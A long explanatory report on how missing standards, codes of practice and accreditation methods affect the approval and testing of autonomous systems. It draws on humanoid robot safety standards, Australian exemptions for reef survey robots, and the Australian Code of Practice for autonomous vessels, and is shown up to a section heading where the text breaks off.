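# Missing Standards and Codes of Practice for Autonomous Systems: Effects on Approval, Testing and Trust

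## How standards get a machine approved, and where autonomy does not fit

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions under uncertain conditions, with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Examples include crewless survey boats, driverless mine trucks, delivery drones and software agents that place orders for a user. Before an autonomous ship, aircraft or road vehicle enters service, its owner or maker usually needs approval, meaning a regulator's permission to operate or sell it. Regulators usually decide by checking whether the machine meets a standard, which is a published document that sets requirements or test methods and that the members of a recognised body have agreed. Most standards in use date from a time when a person operated the machine or stood beside it ready to stop it. An official who uses one to judge a machine with nobody at the controls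 may find that little of it applies.

### From law to certificate

Approval starts with a law that places a duty on someone. For example, a shipowner must keep a ship seaworthy, and a manufacturer must not sell machines that injure workers. A regulator, such as a maritime safety authority, writes more detailed regulations and decides whether to grant approval. Committees of manufacturers, users, researchers and officials write most of the technical content within standards bodies, the best known of which is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

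Someone then has to check the machine against the document. For a vessel, this is a surveyor, who has authority to inspect it and report whether it meets the applicable rules. Surveyors have traditionally inspected hulls and engines rather than software. For a brake or a radio, a test laboratory does the checking. A certifier issues a certificate based on the surveyor's or laboratory's report, and the regulator relies on that certificate when it grants approval. In shipping, one organisation often does several of these jobs. A classification society publishes technical rules for ships and surveys ships against them, often on behalf of governments.

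Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a surveyor, laboratory or certifier is competent to do a stated kind of assessment. A laboratory therefore cannot be accredited for a test that nobody has agreed on. Some Australian documents also use "accreditation" to mean the regulator's permission to operate.

Approval can cover a single machine or thousands built to the same design. Under type approval, the usual system for cars in Europe, an authority approves a design before sale, and the maker may then sell every unit that matches it. If a machine cannot meet a rule, the regulator may grant an exemption (called a waiver in American aviation) that lets it operate anyway, usually for a limited time and with conditions.

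*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and calls it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. In practice, an assessor checks the machine against written requirements. If no requirement covers some aspect of the machine, the assessor has nothing to check that aspect against, however good the machine is.

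Four kinds of text are in play, and they differ in who issues them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Document | Who issues it | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A legislature or regulator | A breach of the law |
| Standard | A recognised standards body | None in itself; a breach where a law or contract adopts the standard |
| Code of practice (written guidance on how to meet a duty) | A regulator, ministry or industry body | Anything from none to evidence in court |
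| Other guidance | Usually the regulator | None in law, though the applicant may have to explain the departure |

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, shows how a voluntary standard can gain legal force. The European standards body CEN approved the text of Part 1 on 3 January 2025, and its rules require members to adopt it unchanged as a national standard (ISO, 2025). Manufacturers may still ignore it at that point. If the European Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine which conforms to it also meets the legal requirements it covers. Elsewhere, a regulation may make a standard compulsory by naming it, or a customer may write it into a contract. In Britain and Australia, a court may treat an approved code of practice as evidence of what an employer should have done.

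Rules also differ in how much they leave open. A prescriptive rule specifies the exact equipment, dimension or procedure, such as a wheelhouse window of a given size. A goal-based rule specifies the result and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it. The applicant normally responds with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Goal-based rules seem better suited to a boat with no wheelhouse, but they shift the difficulty to the assessor, who still needs a threshold for approving the safety case.

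### What an assessor takes from a standard

That threshold is the acceptance criterion. A good standard also supplies shared definitions, a list of hazards to look for, and a test method that gives the same result whoever runs it. According to *Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (2023), the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 covers foreseeable hazards and misuse, protective measures, stopping functions and loss of power, and its second part lists further standards for electrical supply, hydraulics and emergency stops. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the control system's safety functions from a to e, partly by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in ten million for the top grade. Two assessors in different countries who have the same component data should arrive at the same grade.

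ISO is revising its standard for personal care robots, which include household helpers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed text covers hazard identification, risk assessment and scenarios of use, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. The technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee regards this omission as a problem. A manufacturer could follow such a standard fully, and an assessor would still have no figure to check.

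### Four mismatches

Fisher and colleagues reviewed examples of standards for robots, medical equipment, road vehicles, railways and aerospace, and concluded that most existing standards contain little, if anything, about autonomy or uncertainty. They did not claim that their survey was systematic, and they noted exceptions, including BS 8611, a 2016 British guide to ethical hazards in robot design. Six years later, in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) concluded much the same: existing standards do not suit systems that adapt, learn and work in open surroundings. They mention newer work, including IEEE 7009, a standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. They also mention ISO 26262 for road vehicles, but that series addresses failures in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, whether or not a human is driving. The agreement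 between the two documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fisher was also one of the 30 or so people, most of them academics, at the June 2024 workshop that led to the 2026 report.

Many safety rules assign a job to a person: a seafarer keeps a lookout, a driver brakes, a pilot takes over when the autopilot drops out. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that certification is complicated and costly even for airliners and nuclear plants, where designers can tightly restrict the surroundings and humans handle exceptional situations. When the human is removed, the rules still require the duty, but nobody is there to perform it. The assessor has to decide whether a camera and an image classifier count as a lookout, and how well they must perform to count. Moving the person to a remote desk raises the further question of whether somebody who has watched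 a screen for hours can take over in time.

Factories have long protected people from powerful robots by fencing the robots off. Aaron Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation from the standards body ASTM, describes existing standards as written for static, isolated machines. A fence works only if the machine can do its whole job inside it. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids, had to run earlier models of its Digit robot behind barriers, which limited the tasks they could take over, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The company's chief business officer said that nobody could put 150 robots into a warehouse with plexiglass walls around each. Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, uses sensors and software to detect people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. Approving it therefore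 requires someone to judge how reliably it detects people, instead of measuring a fence.

Software poses a different problem, because an approval covers a machine as it was when assessed, and its software can change afterwards. Most standards follow the V-model, in which a team sets the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and deploys the system. DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for approving airborne software, belongs to this tradition. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues that the model is unlikely to suit systems whose functions change in operation, through learning or contact with other machines, and that such systems need certification that continues while they run. Few regulators have a procedure for continuing certification.

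The hardest mismatch is in the specification. Fisher and colleagues write that current approaches often assume that the set of possible hazards is finite, that engineers can identify all of them beforehand, and that the set will not change over the system's lifetime. A press or a conveyor comes close to meeting all three assumptions, but a vehicle in a city does not. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a system that sees a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They also ask how to write a testable requirement to be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate. A tester can count passes and failures only against a statement of correct behaviour, and Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

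The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* breaks the difficulty down further, into fourteen problems:

- Handover of control to a human, and the human's capacity to keep monitoring, concern the absent operator.
- Human-robot interaction, and use across domains (does a robot that copes in a factory cope in a hospital?), concern the absent fence.
- Adaptation concerns software that changes after approval.
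- Bounding behaviour, verification, validation, the training and testing of AI, and the role of simulation all trace back to the incomplete specification.
- Explanations, accident investigation, systems of systems, and the acceptance of risk by regulators and the public fall outside the four mismatches.

The list is a map of open questions and carries no data on how often any of them has held up an approval.

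### An emergency stop for a robot that can fall

The emergency stop on a fixed robot arm cuts the power through a pair of contactors, which are heavy-duty electrical switches. The arm stops and stays still without energy or software, so machine-safety standards treat loss of power as the safe state. But the same button makes a two-legged robot fall. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), and note that even the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 still assumes that loss of power is safe.

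The worked example used a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved one-inch cubes between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, whose beams detect anyone crossing them, guarded the open side. An assessor would normally split the stop function into detection, evaluation and reaction, calculate the hourly probability of dangerous failure for each, and add the three together. For an ordinary emergency stop, a published Siemens example gives about 0.9, 5.0 and 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The total is roughly one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, well inside the top grade.

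The humanoid's sensors and safety controller are ordinary certified components, and the same method works for them, but it fails for the reaction. Instead of contactors, the humanoid uses a wireless message to its own computer, which has no safety rating, and then proprietary balancing software, which must bring the robot to a standing halt and keep it upright. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, so the total cannot be calculated and the stop function as a whole has no grade.

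This gap also affects other calculations. ISO 13855 sets the distance between a light curtain and the hazard as S = K × T + C, where K is a person's approach speed (1.6 metres a second for someone walking), T is the total stopping time, and C allows for how far a hand or body can pass through the beams before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own mechanical stop. A person covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the short side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them as they do. T also depends on where the robot is in its stride. The robot can slow quickly with both feet down, but in mid-step it has to place its foot first, and stopping too abruptly can topple it. An assessor can measure these times but has no standard under which to certify them.

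In the tests the team completed, they cut communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but by the usual statistical calculation they are still compatible with a fall in one stop out of five. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) instead uses a neural network to predict whether the robot could still reach a stable posture if someone pressed the button now. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that project, concede that a prediction learned from data is not by itself a certifiable failure rate. So the walking robot lacks both a standard for its standing halt and the evidence that such a standard would presumably require.

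### ISO 25785-1

A standard for robots that balance actively is in development. According to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from a British manufacturing association that invited comments until April 2025, the standard was proposed because these robots were already working in industrial facilities and no ISO safety standard covered them. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, the personal care standard, does not address industrial settings.

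The new document centres on robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group. That suggests publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project started on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a listing by the German standards body DIN. By June 2026 the ISO text was at the committee-draft stage and under consultation. Once the committee reaches consensus, the draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of the member bodies that vote, as does a final draft (ISO, 2025).

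Once published, the standard will settle less than the robot industry's publicity might suggest. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes. It also excludes freezers, nuclear sites and loads such as molten metal. Part 1 covers the robot, while Part 2, on which work has yet to begin, will cover fitting it into a particular job. China has a broader programme. A draft from its industry ministry proposes at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, on matters from capability grading to safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The government also wants the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, two years before the standards are due.

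### The claim and its rival

Vendors, engineers and officials often argue that missing standards cause delay, extra cost, and doubt among buyers, insurers and the public. On this account, assessors without an agreed criterion reach different judgements, so applicants cannot tell in advance how much evidence will be enough. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, a market analyst's article, lists missing regulations and standards among the most frequently mentioned barriers to large-scale use of humanoids, and adds that for now users bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. Topcu and colleagues blame longer development, higher costs and unavailable insurance on a lack of assurance, which is a broader problem than a lack of standards. Neither source measures the effect. People may often mention a barrier that is small, and vendors have some interest in blaming missing standards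 instead of their products.

Few dispute that the standards are late. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. There is less agreement about the effect of this delay. The rival explanation is that the machines are unproven, so caution would be right with or without a standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, accepts that the standards are not ready, but stresses that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot will handle the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe near people. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, whom Koetsier interviewed, estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the means to learn from failures. Mike Oitzman, an editor at The Robot Report,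 sees a benefit in the two or three years of waiting because it eases the pressure to rush products to market.

The two explanations are hard to separate because each condition helps sustain the other. Topcu and colleagues describe a chicken-or-egg dilemma in which nobody can deploy these systems at scale without proper assurance, or complete that assurance without deploying them at scale. A committee needs operating data to set a sensible limit, but the operator needs approval to collect it. A missing standard does not always lead to refusal, however. The University of York notes that regulators approve some systems they have no agreed way to assess, because they have no grounds for rejecting them. In those cases the missing standard speeds up approval, and people near the machine bear the risk.

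The best way to judge whether a missing standard held up an approval is to look at the evidence the developer had when the regulator made its decision. If the machine had operated safely for years and the application stalled because no one could say what threshold it had to meet, the missing standard is the likely cause. If the developer had little more than a demonstration, the regulator would probably have refused the application under a published standard too, and cited the standard as the reason. The claim that missing standards delay approval is weaker where regulators grant exemptions within weeks, or where approvals come no faster after a new standard is published.

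## Two reef robots in Australia: approval by exemption

For years, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), the national regulator, has let autonomous vessels operate without a standard that fits them, mainly by granting exemptions. *Uncrewed autonomous marine vessels test the limits of maritime safety frameworks* (Humphries, Horne and colleagues, 2022) describes how this system applied to two small underwater robots on the Great Barrier Reef.

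Their article, in the WMU Journal of Maritime Affairs, describes the approval process as the applicants experienced it, with little from AMSA's side. Two of the five authors led the development and approval of the robots. Another, Rachel Horne, worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-backed defence research centre that helped to fund the work and published the code of practice that the article presents as a step forward.

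### The robots and their permits

Queensland University of Technology (QUT) developed RangerBot, a 75-centimetre, 16-kilogram robot that runs for six hours at one knot. It can monitor the reef's health and inject crown-of-thorns starfish, a serious pest there, according to QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef* (2018). The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS), the national agency for tropical marine research, bought some RangerBots. In 2019 it began work with QUT on a larger robot, CoralAUV, which is 1.2 metres long, weighs 35 kilograms and carries cameras and other sensors for repeated reef surveys.

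CoralAUV can follow the contour of a reef by itself, while RangerBot's missions are simpler. Both run on rules written by engineers, although RangerBot's software can also use machine learning. CoralAUV's computer has room for software that would interpret the surroundings and make decisions on that basis, but its authorisation covers only the lower level of autonomy.

Humphries and colleagues write that the two robots would have received the same treatment if they were not autonomous, because they are similar in size and work in the same waters. Instead, AMSA treated them differently, as follows.

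| Date | Institution and robot | AMSA's decision or advice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July to 30 September 2020 | AIMS, RangerBot | Temporary permit for trials |
| 16 September to 16 December 2020 | QUT, RangerBot | Temporary permit for survey and imaging work |
| 17 December 2020 to 17 March 2021 | QUT, RangerBot | Another temporary permit for the same work |
| 24 February to 24 May 2021 | AIMS, CoralAUV | Temporary permit for trials |
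| April 2021 | AIMS, CoralAUV | Advice to apply for a two-year exemption |
| 2021 | QUT, RangerBot | Advice to apply for a five-year exemption |

Each institution also needed permission from the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, which looks mainly at environmental risk. QUT received a permit that ran until 2024 and covered several uses. AIMS first received a permit that lasted only as long as its trial, then obtained another for routine operations in November 2021. The applicants saw no sign that the two agencies worked together. The park authority set conditions, the institutions passed them on to AMSA, and AMSA largely adopted them.

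QUT applied for its first permit in September 2020 and the permit began on the 16th of that month, so AMSA took at most about two weeks. These dates don't include QUT's earlier informal talks with AMSA or its preparation time. Even so, the lack of a standard did not keep RangerBot out of the water. The difficulty came later, when both institutions wanted to continue.

The different advice to the two institutions may reflect how mature their robots were, although Humphries and colleagues present it as a sign of an improvised process. QUT was doing survey work with a robot it had described as ready for reef tests in 2018, whereas AIMS was trialling a prototype. AMSA wanted AIMS to use the two years to gather evidence for a later approval, and apparently meant QUT's five-year exemption to replace the usual certificates. A regulator could reasonably give a mature design longer than an immature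 one. But AMSA had published no policy on how it would approve continuing operations, so neither institution could have predicted the advice it received.

Both pieces of advice were invitations to apply for an exemption, with no guarantee of getting one. AIMS delayed applying because it expected to need outside help with the application and could continue testing in other ways, such as putting the robot on a tether or working with QUT. In 2022 it planned to apply for a five-year exemption, with guidance from QUT.

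### Why a 16-kilogram robot needed an exemption

The Marine Safety (Domestic Commercial Vessel) National Law Act 2012 defines a vessel as almost any craft that can navigate on water, and expressly includes submersibles. A vessel used for commercial, government or research work in Australian waters is normally a domestic commercial vessel, so a research robot one metre long comes under the same law as a ferry.

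Such a vessel normally needs a certificate of survey, which shows that it meets technical requirements, and a certificate of operation, which covers how the owner runs the vessel. The master and crew need certificates of competency. The technical requirements are in the National Standard for Commercial Vessels, whose drafters had conventional boats in mind. Its rules on life rafts, manual fire extinguishers and minimum drinking water make no sense for a robot with nobody aboard.

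The definition of "crew" is another obstacle. The Act defines crew as people employed or engaged "in any capacity on board the vessel", which excludes a technician who supervises a robot from a ship or an office. The definition of "master" has no such phrase, so a person ashore might qualify. But Horne (2022), in *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation*, reported that AMSA had not accepted this argument, even for vessels under 12 metres that need a crew of only one.

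An owner who cannot meet a technical requirement may propose an equivalent means of compliance, such as a different material or pump, which must be at least as effective as the standard solution. But according to AMSA's *Autonomous vessels in Australia*, nobody can apply for an equivalent means of compliance on crewing. A crewless vessel therefore needs an exemption, no matter how well it is built.

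AMSA grants two kinds of exemption. A general exemption covers a class of vessels, people or operations. The 90-day permits for the reef robots came under a general exemption for temporary operations. A specific exemption covers a particular vessel or person, and the applicant must show extraordinary reasons for being unable to comply. AMSA may grant a specific exemption only if the exemption, together with its conditions, will not jeopardise the safety of a vessel or a person on board a vessel. Read literally, that test does not cover a diver in the water, although a careful official would presumably consider the diver's safety.

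AMSA's policy also requires autonomous vessels to be as safe as crewed ones. This is a loose acceptance criterion, because the policy specifies no measure of safety. For a 16-kilogram robot, it is hard even to choose a crewed vessel for a fair comparison.

Horne attributed the reliance on exemptions to the structure of the law. The Act itself requires the certificates, so AMSA cannot remove the requirement through its marine orders, the more detailed rules it makes under the Act. She proposed that Parliament let marine orders determine which vessels need a certificate and which standards apply to them. Britain dealt with the smallest craft more simply by exempting autonomous vessels of less than 2.5 metres as a class from August 2024, subject to conditions, under *MGN 702 Amendment 1*. AMSA's power to make general exemptions seems to allow something similar.

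### Ninety days and no guidance on evidence

In place of the certificates, AIMS and QUT had to persuade AMSA that the robot was safe, the mission was sound, the operator was competent, and the software would behave predictably. AIMS assessed the risks to the environment, the robot, the ship and staff deploying it, and other people at sea. It then proposed a control for each risk. QUT did much the same, and stressed that RangerBot was small and could not hit anything with much energy.

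Humphries and colleagues argue that assessing a robot from first principles in this way may be safer than certifying it under rules for crewed boats. Those rules omit some of the most serious hazards of an autonomous vessel: a lithium battery can catch fire while charging, an intruder can interfere with the controls, and a fault that a crew would have repaired can end the mission.

However, AMSA had no public guidelines on the test evidence it wanted. The exemption form required an analysis of possible faults and their effects, but applicants had to choose the remedies themselves. They might, for example, program the robot to surface if it drifted out of its area or ran low on power, but nobody had specified how many successful trials would show that this worked. According to the article, the developers were in effect writing the rules for their own regulation. Both institutions spent many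 hours on supporting systems and documents for every hour in the water.

The 90-day permits made it harder to collect evidence. Both institutions considered two years a realistic development cycle, in which engineers build a version, test it at sea and improve it. A single test can take three months from mobilisation to putting its lessons into practice, so each permit covered about one test. A two-year programme would have needed roughly eight permits. AMSA staff assessed each application separately, and their understanding of autonomy varied. A developer who had booked a ship for the following season could not be sure of having permission to use it.

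Some conditions also suited a short trial better than a long one. AIMS had to broadcast a radio warning every few minutes that autonomous systems were at work. This would have been a burden over months of testing, and much of its intended audience would not have heard it, because the public in inshore waters mostly relies on mobile phones.

A software bug in one device that AIMS dealt with shows how difficult the evidence question can be. If someone ran a particular mission configuration at a particular time, the device would set off for its home waypoint in China. Humphries and colleagues do not name the device, but they describe it as a "black box", meaning that its users could not inspect the control software, so AIMS had no way to predict this behaviour. AIMS did understand CoralAUV's control logic and could judge what that robot would do on a complex reef.

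More sea trials would probably not have revealed the bug, because a tester would have had to choose the right mission at the right time. A requirement for suppliers to disclose every automatic return point might have revealed it, and so might access to the software's rules. Suppliers often withhold those rules from the regulator, and sometimes the operator, for commercial reasons. The bug is therefore a reason to have a standard, but only one that covers disclosure as well as performance at sea.

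### Surveyors and software

Even with full access to the code, AMSA would have needed someone able to examine it. In a submission that Trusted Autonomous Systems sent to a government review on 30 March 2022, Horne wrote that accredited marine surveyors generally lack the skills, qualifications or experience to check the safety of software or the performance of algorithms. The national standard covered neither subject. A surveyor could attend a sea trial and confirm that the hull stayed watertight, but had no written requirement for judging the program that steered the vessel.

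She recommended that the government widen the range of people who can become accredited surveyors and add new categories of accreditation. She also pointed out that machine-learning software may change after approval, and that a prototype may be replaced after only six months. A survey system for boats that stay in service for decades is poorly suited to both.

The submission includes no test or poll of surveyors to support the point about skills. It was also advocacy, because the centre was then proposing a new unit to provide regulatory support to the industry. But AIMS, which would have bought such support rather than sold it, reached a similar view of the law. In its own submission to the review, AIMS called the legislation "not fit for purpose" for regulating uncrewed systems safely, partly because it did not address their new hazards.

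Horne's broadest claim was that every owner of an autonomous vessel had to seek an exemption. Two years later, Horne, Grimley and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels* that all autonomous vessels to date had relied on exemptions from the civil rules. All seven authors worked for the Australian defence force's seaworthiness regulator, which Horne had joined, but they were repeating a finding from a 2022 Trusted Autonomous Systems document and had not made a new count. The claim does fit the law as AMSA applied it.

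### The navy's approach

Australia's defence forces have a separate system, which Horne described as the opposite of the civil one. A civil owner starts with a list of certificates and asks to be exempted from some. In defence, the official responsible for a vessel proposes the standards it should meet for its intended task.

The Defence Seaworthiness Management System is goal-based. Its stated aim is to make the task as likely as possible to succeed while removing or reducing risks to people and the environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". Anyone who wants to use an autonomous vessel that no existing seaworthiness case covers must describe how the forces will operate and support it, prepare a safety case and register the vessel. Horne and colleagues list hazards that the safety case might need to address, including false satellite-positioning signals, collisions with marine life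 and the loss of the vessel at sea. They argue that the system can handle autonomous vessels if the regulator supplies good guidance, but they worked for the regulator and so were not neutral.

Many vessels meant for the navy cannot rely on this system alone. Under the civil law, a warship or other military vessel must be under the command of a member of the armed forces, carry external marks of nationality and have a crew under military discipline. A prototype that a company builds and civilians test usually meets none of these conditions, so AMSA's rules apply until the armed forces take it over. Legal scholars think an autonomous vessel could count as a defence vessel, but no court had decided the matter when the 2024 paper appeared.

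The navy has also been adding detailed rules to its goals. Its new classification authority has published a prescriptive rulebook for naval vessels, and by 2024 it planned to add a division for remote and autonomous systems. In October 2026 the defence seaworthiness programme issued its first Naval Permit to Operate to the Lightfish, an autonomous surface vessel, according to Naval Today's *Australia approves SEASAT Lightfish for naval operations* (2026).

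### The Australian Code of Practice

In April 2022, Trusted Autonomous Systems tried to fill the gap for civil vessels by publishing the Australian Code of Practice, which covers how to design, build, survey and operate autonomous and remotely controlled vessels. Its models were an earlier British industry code and one from the classification society Lloyd's Register. The Australian code is voluntary. Owners can cite it as evidence of good practice when they apply to AMSA, but AMSA is not legally required to accept it.

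The Australian arm of Gibbs & Cox, a ship-design firm, ran the fullest published trial of the code. Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024) describe in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS)* how the firm used the code for EMAPS, a new surface vessel that draws its power from the environment. EMAPS is 5.85 metres long and weighs 1,200 kilograms fully loaded. Software controls the vessel while an operator ashore watches and can take over at any time.

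According to Stotz and colleagues, the code applies to surface vessels shorter than 12 metres with an operating speed of no more than 10 knots. Its steps are practical. The builder:

- writes a concept of operations, which sets out what the vessel will do, where, and under whose supervision;
- assesses the risks in the design;
- sets up a safety management system for operations and emergencies;
- works out how many people the operation needs and what skills they must have;
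- completes a design record that checks the vessel against the international collision regulations;
- complies with the chapters of the code that apply to that type of vessel.

The collision regulations need separate treatment because they depend on a seafarer's judgement. They require a "proper" lookout and a "safe" speed, and experienced people decide what those words mean in fog or heavy traffic. An annex to the code, which the centre wrote with the consultancy Frazer-Nash, restates the purpose of each rule, lists the capabilities a vessel needs to comply with it, and helps operators work out when the rule applies. A designer can then check whether the vessel's cameras and software provide those capabilities.

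Gibbs & Cox found the documents "invaluable" for understanding which AMSA processes to follow. The most useful parts were the design record and worked examples for two similar vessels, which showed the engineers what an adequate answer looked like. They found the formal method for listing possible failures less useful than writing the operating procedures and emergency plans, which exposed more risks. The formal analysis mainly caught risks that this writing had missed.

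The code did not settle whether EMAPS needed a survey. Read literally, both the code and AMSA's guidance required a certificate because the vessel can reach 17 knots. AMSA's staff told the firm that the intent of the guidance supported an exemption instead. Another applicant who had the same documents but had not spoken to the staff might have paid for a certificate.

The code helped the firm organise its application, but there were larger gaps in what the firm could prove. EMAPS fitted none of AMSA's vessel categories, and there were still no criteria for judging the software. Stotz and colleagues made 16 recommendations, including a process for certifying autonomy software and shore control stations, standards for software assurance and cyber security, and requirements for what a vessel should do if it loses communications or power. These are close to the subjects that Horne had said surveyors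 could not assess.

The firm hired accredited surveyors early and called its dealings with them and AMSA "extremely positive", a better experience than Horne's account might suggest. But these surveyors specialised in vessel structure and electrical systems, so the firm's experience does not contradict what Horne wrote about software. The trial also does not show that the code shortens approval, because the firm had drafted its exemption applications but not yet submitted them. It planned to start with 14 days of sea trials, continue under 90-day permits, and then apply for a specific exemption, much as the reef teams had.

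### Whether the exemptions led to reform

Humphries and colleagues criticise the exemptions but do not call them a failure. The exemptions got two unfamiliar robots into the water and brought developers, many from outside shipbuilding, into contact with officials who had seen little autonomous technology. Officials learned how the machines behaved, and developers learned what worried a safety regulator. Humphries and colleagues credit this exchange with helping to produce national reforms, including the code, and argue that such experience can inform international rules. On this view, a standard drafted in 2019 would have come too early because nobody yet knew what it should contain.

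The argument has some force, but the same article found no evidence that anyone had kept information about developers' progress through the system for use in later decisions. Individual officials may have learned a good deal, but if they left, the next applicant would have to start again. The main reform cited in the article, the code, also came from Trusted Autonomous Systems, not from AMSA.

Later events partly support this. In 2021 Humphries and colleagues found that AMSA's team appeared to lack applied expertise, but in 2023 Gibbs & Cox found it responsive and well informed. AIMS's *ReefWorks granted Australia's first permit-free marine tech testing status* (2023) reports that in May 2023 AMSA allowed five years of permit-free testing at AIMS's ReefWorks range near Townsville, which dealt with the problem of short permits, though only there.

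AMSA's changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly prolonged the exemptions. The *Marine Safety (Certificates of operation) Exemption 2025* (2025) runs from July 2025 to June 2030. In December 2025 the agency also remade the general exemption for certificates of survey. According to AMSA, a provision added to the exemption for temporary operations has, since March 2025, let vessels operate for up to 12 months while their owners correct minor non-conformances. AMSA probably would not treat the absence of a crew as a minor non-conformance.

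Under a more substantial proposal in AMSA's *Consultation* (2026), the recognised organisations that would survey "novel" vessels would also write technical specifications for them. AMSA's example is an 11.8-metre electric boat that rises out of the water on foils. The existing national standard would cover its hull structure, and a classification society's rules would cover its battery. Neither fully covers the system that controls the foils, so the builder would have to demonstrate stable operation, safe transitions and a controlled fallback if the system fails. The recognised organisation would check these through design review, surveys and sea trials.

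The same method could suit software that replaces a crew, since it specifies required behaviour where no technical rule exists. But the proposal mentions batteries and alternative fuels, not autonomy. Under AMSA's existing policy, an autonomous vessel counts as novel only if it is longer than 12 metres or meant to carry people, according to WAFIC's *New policy for assessment and certification of ‘novel’ vessels*, a notice from a fishing industry body. RangerBot, CoralAUV and EMAPS are all too small to qualify. The consultation closed in April 2026, and AMSA proposes that the changes take effect on 1 February 2027.

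No project in AMSA's regulatory programme for the year to June 2027 mentions autonomous vessels, but some could affect them. One will review the policy on novel vessels, and another will update the standards for about 18,000 vessels that do not need a survey, partly to accommodate emerging technologies. AMSA is also redesigning its accreditation scheme for marine surveyors over several years. The redesign could create a category for people who can assess software, as Horne proposed in 2022, but AMSA has not said it will.

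## Test sites and laboratories without an agreed test method

If AMSA creates a category of surveyor for software, those surveyors will need something to check the software against. Test sites already have this problem. A developer can rent a stretch of sea or airspace, run a machine there for a month and collect a lot of data, but the data help with approval only if a regulator trusts how the developer produced them. For ordinary products, that trust usually depends on accreditation.

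### What an accreditation covers

Three international standards set out what an accreditation body looks for.

| Standard | Who it applies to | What the accreditation names |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Each test method, with any limits |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | The kind of item, and the requirements they inspect it against |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | The kind of product, and the standard or scheme they certify it to |

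The accreditation body sends technical experts to watch the staff work, check the instruments' calibration and look for conflicts of interest. They return at intervals. They can judge only the work they watched, since a laboratory that measures braking distances well may have no expertise in radio interference. Each accreditation therefore has a scope, which lists the tasks it covers.

The Future Mobility Testing and Research Centre, on an old airfield at Cudal in New South Wales, has a typical scope of accreditation. Transport for NSW's brochure, *Future Mobility Testing and Research Centre*, advertises it as a leader in testing automated and driver-assistance systems. In August 2026, the site's *Scope of Accreditation* from the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA), which accredits Australian laboratories, listed only four procedures. All four are protocols from ANCAP, the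 Australasian car-safety rating programme, and they cover emergency braking for other cars, lane support, braking and steering to protect pedestrians and cyclists, and speed assistance except for one clause. Some scopes are narrower still. NATA's *Scope of Accreditation* for a laboratory that tests military equipment limits its damp-heat tests to 95 percent relative humidity.

Cudal may test a driverless shuttle for a paying customer, but the accreditation doesn't cover that work. Two standards offer partial ways round this. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory write its own method and seek accreditation for it, provided the laboratory shows that the method measures what it is meant to. Accreditation would then confirm that the staff run the test competently, but a regulator could still regard it as the wrong test. ISO/IEC 17020 is looser, because it lets inspectors use professional judgement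 against general requirements. An inspection body could in principle assess an autonomous boat this way, but two inspectors might well disagree about it.

### What a published method adds

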